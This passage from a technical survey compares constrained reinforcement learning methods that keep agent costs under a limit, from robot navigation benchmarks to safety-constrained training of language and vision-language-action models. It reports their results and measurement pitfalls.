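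These results are strong evidence that SteinGate makes violations rare, but the check cannot limit their severity. The check cuts off costs at the limit, so it treats an episode with a cost of 26 the same as one with a cost of 400. It can also miss rare violations, because each update on the Goal tasks uses only 16 episodes. A batch of 16 from policy B would contain no bad episode 13% of the time.

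The published settings also raise doubts about how much the Stein discrepancy contributes. The risk function's setting of 0.5 appears to mean that an episode counts as risky once it uses half its budget. On that reading, the default reference has a risk of about 0.11, so $U$ always exceeds 0.10 and the check always fails. The agent could then pursue reward only through a fallback, which replaces $U$ with the measured risk when almost no recent episode has used its full budget. The method would amount to a simpler rule that keeps about 90% of episodes under half their budget. Policy A, which always uses 96% of its budget, would fail this rule.

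### Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization: penalising only the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the average-cost constraint with a limit on the average excess:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\; C - d)\bigr] \le 0 .$$

Low-cost episodes can no longer offset high-cost ones. The average excess over the limit is 0 for policy A and 21 for policy B. Taken literally, the condition doesn't allow any episode to exceed the limit. A multiplier trained on it could only rise, as with a cost limit of zero, so Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small tolerance.

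Utility-constrained policies (UCP) is a method that builds on SAC. As in SautéRL, the policy receives the remaining budget as an input. But once the budget is used up, UCP penalizes each further unit of cost, so the agent still has a reason to limit further cost. UCP's critic predicts the distribution of future reward and cost, not just the average, because the expected excess depends on the whole distribution.

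Each training episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, so the designer can choose a limit after training by changing one input. The table compares versions of the method on the easier Goal task with the Car robot, at a limit of 25, using five seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed.

| Constraint and training | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
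|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, one agent for all limits | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost, one agent for all limits (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Average cost, trained only for 25 | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess cost, trained only for 25 | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

When one agent was used for all limits, penalising only the cost above the limit cut the share of episodes over the limit by about three-quarters and reduced the return by 2%. When each agent was trained for a single limit, the same penalty nearly eliminated these episodes but reduced the return by 18%. Under this penalty, the agent used for all limits had a higher return than the single-limit agents but exceeded the limit about 13 times as often.

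This is the clearest of the experiments on stricter readings, because the agents in each pair differ only in their constraint. Both average-cost agents met the limit of 25 on average but exceeded it in about a third of their episodes.

### Survival: where two kinds of constraint part ways

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, drop the budget. In their method, an episode "continues" after a step with cost $c$ with probability $e^{-\lambda c}$, where $\lambda$ sets how harshly a violation counts, but the simulation doesn't have to stop. A violation reduces the value of that step and all later ones because training multiplies their rewards by this probability.

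To compare this with a budget, let $G$ be the cost accumulated by a random stopping time that matches the discount factor. The average of $G$ equals the ordinary discounted cost. The two constraints are then

$$\mathbb{E}[G] \le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\lambda G}\bigr] \ge \rho ,$$

where $\rho$ is the required probability of survival.

If $G$ is the cost of a whole episode, policies A and B show how far average cost and survival probability can diverge. At $\lambda = 0.05$, A survives with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.88. B's probability is higher because its harm falls in a few episodes, and once an episode is almost certain to have ended, more cost barely changes its chance of survival. If B's bad episodes cost 2,000 instead of 200, its survival probability would still be 0.88, but its average cost would be 240. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in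 general, average cost can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same.

The two constraints agree if the probability that $G$ is at least $b$ equals $e^{-b/\tau}$ for some constant $\tau$. The average cost is then at most $d$ exactly when survival is at least $1/(1+\lambda d)$, which is one-sixth for $d = 25$ and $\lambda = 0.2$.

The costs of unconstrained agents were measured on Safety-Gymnasium tasks to see how often this case arises. The closest matches were two running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. The clearest mismatch was the Button task with the Car robot, where versions with a fixed $\lambda$ either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of their reward. On the Point robot's Goal task, neither of the two survival-based algorithms met the limit after a million steps. After three million, the SAC-based one averaged a return of 18.1 and a cost of 23.3 ± 11.4, so its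 average cost was within the limit of 25, but the spread extended well above it.

The method's main application is simulated human walking, with limits on speed, joint torque and the force of each footstep. Exceeding a limit is a sign that the gait is getting worse, and a good step later does not make up for it. On a model with 90 muscles, the survival-based agent's gait matched human measurements 62.9% at its best, compared with 64.6% for EWA, a specialised method. The agent reached its best match after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for EWA, but its final gait required slightly more muscle effort. Milosevic and colleagues suggest that EWA's lower-effort gait might not be possible within their limits, since EWA exceeded them.

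### Who sets the number

The limit of 25 is a benchmark convention. The designers of Safety-Gymnasium specified it for their own evaluations, and later papers adopted it to make their results comparable. The task-specific limits in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* also serve to compare methods. Both choices are reasonable for that purpose, but neither is based on how much harm is acceptable.

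Wagner and colleagues object that a positive limit confuses the problem with the settings of the algorithm. They estimate that learning requires a cost of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on Point Push, and well below 1 on the circle and speed-limit tasks. A limit chosen because an algorithm needs it to learn describes the algorithm rather than the problem. They also argue that a positive limit stands for an arbitrary "acceptable risk" when any cost means a catastrophe.

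Their own method still requires this choice. They tested required shares of the cost reduction from 0.6 to 0.9 and found that higher values gave more safety and less reward, so picking 0.75 meant picking a point on that trade-off. People outside the project would struggle to debate whether 0.75 is the right share, though they can debate whether 15 unsafe steps are too many.

The walking experiments are a better model for stating limits, although the researchers tuned the limits to get the most human-like gait. A specialist in biomechanics can interpret a limit of 80 newton-metres of torque at the knee and could replace it with a better number.

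UCP lets a designer see how much return each limit gives up before choosing one. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained a version with separate budgets for three kinds of cost: entering hazards, touching vases and making vases move. On the harder Goal task with the Car robot, the return was −0.33 with all three budgets at 0. Raising only the hazard budget to 25 increased the return to 2.36, while raising only the budget for moving vases increased it to 6.58. This information is useful, but a designer could be tempted to choose a limit for its return and justify the harm afterwards.

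### When to use an average and when to use a strict limit

An average is the right measure when a low cost in one episode makes up for a high cost in another, as is often the case with battery use, mechanical wear and fuel. Wagner and colleagues accept average limits for such costs, and Milosevic and colleagues accept them for fuel and total exposure. A strict limit on each episode would reduce reward unnecessarily, because it would stop a delivery robot from making one long trip after several short ones.

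The argument for an average limit fails when the harm is irreversible. A collision that injures someone is no less serious because the previous seven trips were safe. An average limit can also permit taking a safe route half the time and an unsafe route the other half, which few people would accept if the cost were injuries.

The main objection to strict limits is that they may be impossible to meet. If every useful action carries some risk, an agent with a limit of zero can comply only by doing nothing, and learning often collapses before the limit reaches zero. In the SB-TRPO comparison, the agent with the highest safety probability on either Goal task reached 89% but had a negative reward. Wagner and colleagues reply that the limit should stay at zero and that other safeguards should operate once the agent is in use. Where a designer needs a guarantee, Milosevic and colleagues likewise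 recommend adding a mechanism such as shielding, which blocks unsafe actions.

A second difficulty is proving that violations are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes exceed a limit, a designer needs about 300 test episodes in a row without a violation. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 do takes about 30,000. That many may be practical in a simulator but rarely are on a real robot.

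Neither objection justifies returning to an average for harms that do not average out. A limit on the chance of exceeding the threshold, or on the worst few per cent of episodes, can allow some risk and still rule out policy B. The UCP results suggest that such limits can be met without giving up too much reward, at least on one task. A designer can also combine readings, using an average for battery wear and a strict limit for collisions, as long as each has its own cost function.

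## Cost thresholds in training language and robot-control models

Developers can train a large pretrained model under a cost threshold much as they would train a small robot controller. For a language model, the state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole answer, and an episode usually lasts one step. The main difference is that the cost is usually another trained model's estimate, because no simple program can count harmful answers as exactly as a simulator can count collisions.

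### Safe RLHF

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers with high predicted reward. Each choice combines judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but also more harmful than a refusal.

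Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements. Crowdworkers ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harm rankings and labels trained a cost model $C$. For a pair in which $y_1$ is the more harmful answer, the cost model's loss is

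$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\bigr) \;-\; \log\sigma\bigl(s_1 C(y_1)\bigr) \;-\; \log\sigma\bigl(s_2 C(y_2)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the model to rank answers by harm. The other two push unsafe answers above 0 and safe ones below it, which gives a threshold of 0 a meaning.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to require every answer to have a cost of at most 0. They considered this too hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead, using a multiplier adjusted as in PPO-Lagrangian. They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data.

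The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo rating, a score based on human judges' pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means judges would prefer the new model's answer to the old one's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced the two goals as well as the adjustable multiplier.

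These results are strong because people as well as the cost model judged the final answers. But the constraint is looser than it looks, because a very safe answer from the language model has a cost well below 0 and can offset a harmful one, whereas costs in the robot tasks were never negative. If 90% of answers have a cost of −3 and the other 10% are harmful, with a cost of 20, the average is −0.7, which meets the threshold.

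Several later methods keep the separate reward and cost models but change how they enforce the limit:

- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images as well as text.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty.
- *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs relative to a reference model, so that safe answers cannot simply offset harmful ones.
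- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while it generates an answer.

### GRPO and the problem of combining first

PPO needs a critic to estimate how good an average answer would be. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) saves the expense of training one. It samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

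$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} .$$

Training then makes answers with a positive score more likely and the others less likely.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) presents Constrained GRPO, a method for training under a cost threshold that standardises reward and cost separately and then combines them. The paper shows that the more obvious approach, which computes $R_i - \lambda C_i$ for each answer and then standardises the result, distorts the balance between reward and cost.

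Suppose a group has four outputs with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and costs of 0, 10, 0 and 0. At $\lambda = 0.1$, combining rewards and costs before standardising gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the costly success gets the same score as a failure. The table shows the standardised scores.

| Output | Reward | Cost | Combined first, λ = 0.1 | Combined first, λ = 1 | Standardised separately, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
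| Clean success | 1 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.74 | 1.58 |
| Costly success | 1 | 10 | −0.58 | −1.72 | −0.73 |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.49 | −0.42 |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.49 | −0.42 |

Standardising reward and cost separately ranks the costly success below the failures. Combining them before standardising can do the same if $\lambda$ is larger, but at $\lambda = 1$ the clean success scores only 0.25 more than a failure, compared with 2.31 at $\lambda = 0.1$. A gap this small means the agent has almost stopped learning to do the task.

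This happens because the multiplier also changes the standard deviation that divides the combined score. According to Girgis and colleagues' formula, raising $\lambda$ tenfold here increases the effective weight on cost only from 1.00 to 1.07, but reduces the effective weight on reward from 1.15 to 0.12. If reward and cost are standardised separately, each weight affects only its own term.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) reports an even clearer failure. On harmful prompts, the reward is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer helps with the harmful request, and the cost is $p$ itself. The combined score is $1 - (1+\lambda)p$, and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the factor $1+\lambda$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 with no benefit. On held-out prompts, 10.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO without a limit.

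A drawback of separate standardisation is that it discards the size of the cost. If the costly success had a cost of 0.01 instead of 10, all four scores in the last column would stay the same. This matters less for Girgis and colleagues, who record each violation as 0 or 1, than for methods with graded costs, where standardisation can make tiny differences between safe outputs look important. Han also tested subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, which preserves the size of the differences. With a corrected cost signal, this version had a harmful-answer rate of 6.1%, compared with 4.8% for separate standardisation.

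### SafeDojo: practising in a learned world model

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training them by trial and error on a real robot risks breaking things. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a method that instead trains them inside a world model, a network that predicts video of what would happen after each movement.

For each starting image and instruction, the robot model proposes 16 movement sequences, and the world model predicts the results eight control steps at a time. One network scores each predicted frame for task success. Another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step, using the planned movements and the world model's internal state. The reward is the average success score, and the cost is the average of the 16 highest collision probabilities. SafeDojo standardises the reward and cost separately, as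 in Constrained GRPO, and adjusts a multiplier to keep the average cost at or below 0.2.

Under that budget, more than 20% of attempts can end in a collision. If each of the 16 riskiest steps had a 20% chance of contact, the chance of at least one contact would be 20% if contact always occurred at all 16 steps or none, but 97% if the steps were independent.

The simulated tests placed obstacles either near the target object (Level I) or along the robot's path (Level II). All methods trained only on Level I. The table compares SafeDojo with SafeVLA and the starting model. SafeVLA is an earlier method that trains robot models under a cost threshold without a world model. The starting model had learned only from collision-free demonstrations. A safe success is a completed task with no collision.

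| Method | Level I: success | Level I: safe success | Level II: success | Level II: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo's lead of about eight percentage points on Level I almost disappears on Level II. On Level I, about 17% of completed tasks involved a collision for both SafeDojo and SafeVLA, compared with 25% for the starting model. SafeDojo achieved more safe successes than SafeVLA because it completed more tasks.

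On a real robot arm, SafeDojo had the best averages over five tasks, with 76% success and 70% safe success. The real-robot training used 50 demonstrations per task, all of them collision-free. The number of trials was modest, so these results mainly show that the method can transfer to a physical robot.

The multiplier's starting value strongly affected the results. On one task, the safe success rate was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, so the multiplier had little time to adjust. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a cost 0.1 below the budget, 20 updates would lower it by only 0.1. In such short runs, the multiplier acts partly like a fixed penalty, which it is meant to replace.

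The chosen version of the robot model had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit. The SafeDojo paper acknowledges that this does not establish that the robot would meet a cost limit in use. The figure depends on the collision estimates and the predicted video, and errors in the video can build up over a long task.

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) instead obtain the cost from a general vision-language model, which answers five questions about each frame, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. They convert the weighted answers into a safety score using one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. Training improves only reward where a critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and only safety elsewhere. Across five environments, the method reduced cost by 57% on average and raised the success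 rate by 13 percentage points compared with SafeVLA. The labels are easy to collect but crude, because every frame of an unsafe episode counts as unsafe, even those from long before anything went wrong.

### Did cost stay under the limit on new inputs?

A multiplier responds only to cost measured during training. It is more useful to test whether the trained model stays under the limit on inputs that were not in its training data, and recent results on this are mixed.

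Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a test into their method, HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest with a stricter constraint, which adds a margin to the average cost. They then calculate an upper bound on the average cost over the reserved prompts:

$$\text{average cost} + t\,\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{m}},$$

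where $m$ is the number of reserved answers and $t$ depends on the required confidence. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns no model. For example, suppose the average cost is −0.3, the standard deviation is 6 and the threshold is 0. At 90% confidence, the bound is about −0.18 with 4,000 answers, so the model passes. With 100 answers it is about 0.47, so the model fails.

Chittepu and colleagues tested thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 on a large held-out dataset. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each result comes from a single run. In a separate experiment with a threshold of 0, HC-RLHF returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. If the trials were independent, these results are just enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the permitted 10%.

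Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, measured cost by the answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words), so they needed no judge. They trained a mathematical reasoning model to stay within an average token budget, penalizing only tokens over the budget. A version that also rewarded answers for being shorter than the budget collapsed into extremely short, useless output.

During training, the average answer length settled near the budget. On four held-out mathematics benchmarks, the average exceeded every budget tested, by 23% at the loosest and 64% at the tightest. Token counts are exact, so measurement error cannot explain the excess. The test problems were probably harder on average, and the test allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, compared with about 4,000 in training. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model averaged 1,556 on the MATH benchmark and 3,976 on AIME, a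 set of competition problems.

With the 2,000-token budget, LACONIC still cut the original model's average response length by 52% and lowered its accuracy only from 51.1% to 50.3%. But a company that needed an average below 2,000 tokens on these benchmarks would have had to train with a lower budget.

Girgis and colleagues tested Constrained GRPO on a vision-language model that plans a car's route. They set a 1% limit on violations of each of three rules, which cover collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the correct direction. The table gives held-out results for all four studies.

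| Study | Limit | Held-out result | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chittepu and colleagues | Average learned cost of 0, −4, −7, −9 or −12 | Below each threshold | Yes, one run each |
| Liu and colleagues, *LACONIC* | Average of 2,000, 1,750, 1,500 or 1,000 tokens | 2,462, 2,410, 2,119 and 1,643 tokens | No |
| Girgis and colleagues | 1% violations of each driving rule | 4.3%, 7.2% and 1.1% in real scenes | No |
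| Han | 10% harmful answers | 4.8% on the main test, 12.8% on an unfamiliar benchmark | Only on the main test |

The driving test used deliberately difficult scenes, and violations rose to 10–17% in artificial scenes where the car had to correct a mistake. PPO-Lagrangian also failed to meet the collision and drivable-area limits in the real scenes, but met the direction limit. Combining reward and cost before standardising them led to more violations of every rule than Constrained GRPO did.

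Han's main result is a weaker test of compliance than it appears in the table, because ordinary GRPO without a limit already produced only 8.9% harmful answers. In another set of runs with limits of 20%, 10% and 5%, the harmful-answer rates on held-out prompts were 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%, so only the run with the 5% limit exceeded its limit.

### When the cost is itself an estimate

A model can pass the held-out test in HC-RLHF and still do harm, because the test's guarantee covers the cost model's scores and not harm as people would judge it. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users' prompts do not change after training, though they acknowledge that people may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

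Cost models make many mistakes. One that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of answers as safe or unsafe and correctly ranked 70% of pairs by harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the released unified cost model to measure harm.

A further problem with HC-RLHF is that nothing in its training ties the threshold it can reliably enforce to the boundary between safe and harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between answers and left out the safe and unsafe labels. Comparisons depend only on differences in cost, so adding 5 to every cost would leave the training loss unchanged but could turn a pass at a threshold of 0 into a failure.

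Han analysed what happens when a cost model ranks answers well but gets the average wrong. Let $b$ be the amount by which the model overstates the true rate of harm, and $\varepsilon$ the limit. The multiplier stops changing when the estimated rate equals the limit, so the true rate settles at

$$\varepsilon - b .$$

With a limit of 10%, a model that overestimates the rate of harm by 4 percentage points leads to a true rate of 6%, and one that underestimates it by 4 points leads to a true rate of 14%. In both cases, the rate recorded during training is exactly 10%. If the model overestimates the rate by more than the limit, no policy can satisfy the constraint, and the multiplier rises to its maximum.

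This occurred in Han's experiments, which also limited refusals of harmless requests to 10%. The scorer, a small open language model, estimated the refusal rate at 18% when the true rate was 2%. The refusal multiplier therefore rose even though the model rarely refused, which made the limit on harmful answers harder to meet. Han corrected the average by fitting a conversion from the scorer's estimates to labels from a stronger language model. About 200 labels per question reduced the error to around one percentage point.

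With the correction, harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 4.8% over three training runs. On HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful requests in images and was not used in training, the rate fell from 28.9% with ordinary GRPO to 12.8%, which is still above the 10% limit.

A correction made before training may become inaccurate during training. Han found that the scorer's error on refusals stayed nearly constant as the policy changed, but its error on harm did not. This is a particular risk because training favours answers with a low estimated cost, including harmful ones whose cost the scorer underestimates. Han therefore collected labels for answers produced throughout an earlier training run, not just those from the starting model.

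The same language model supplied the labels for the correction and for the final test, so the two could share mistakes. To check this, Han based the correction on a different model's labels, which gave 6.6% harmful answers instead of 6.1% in the version without division by the standard deviation. Han also compared the judge with a human annotator who saw the images, and the two agreed closely (kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).
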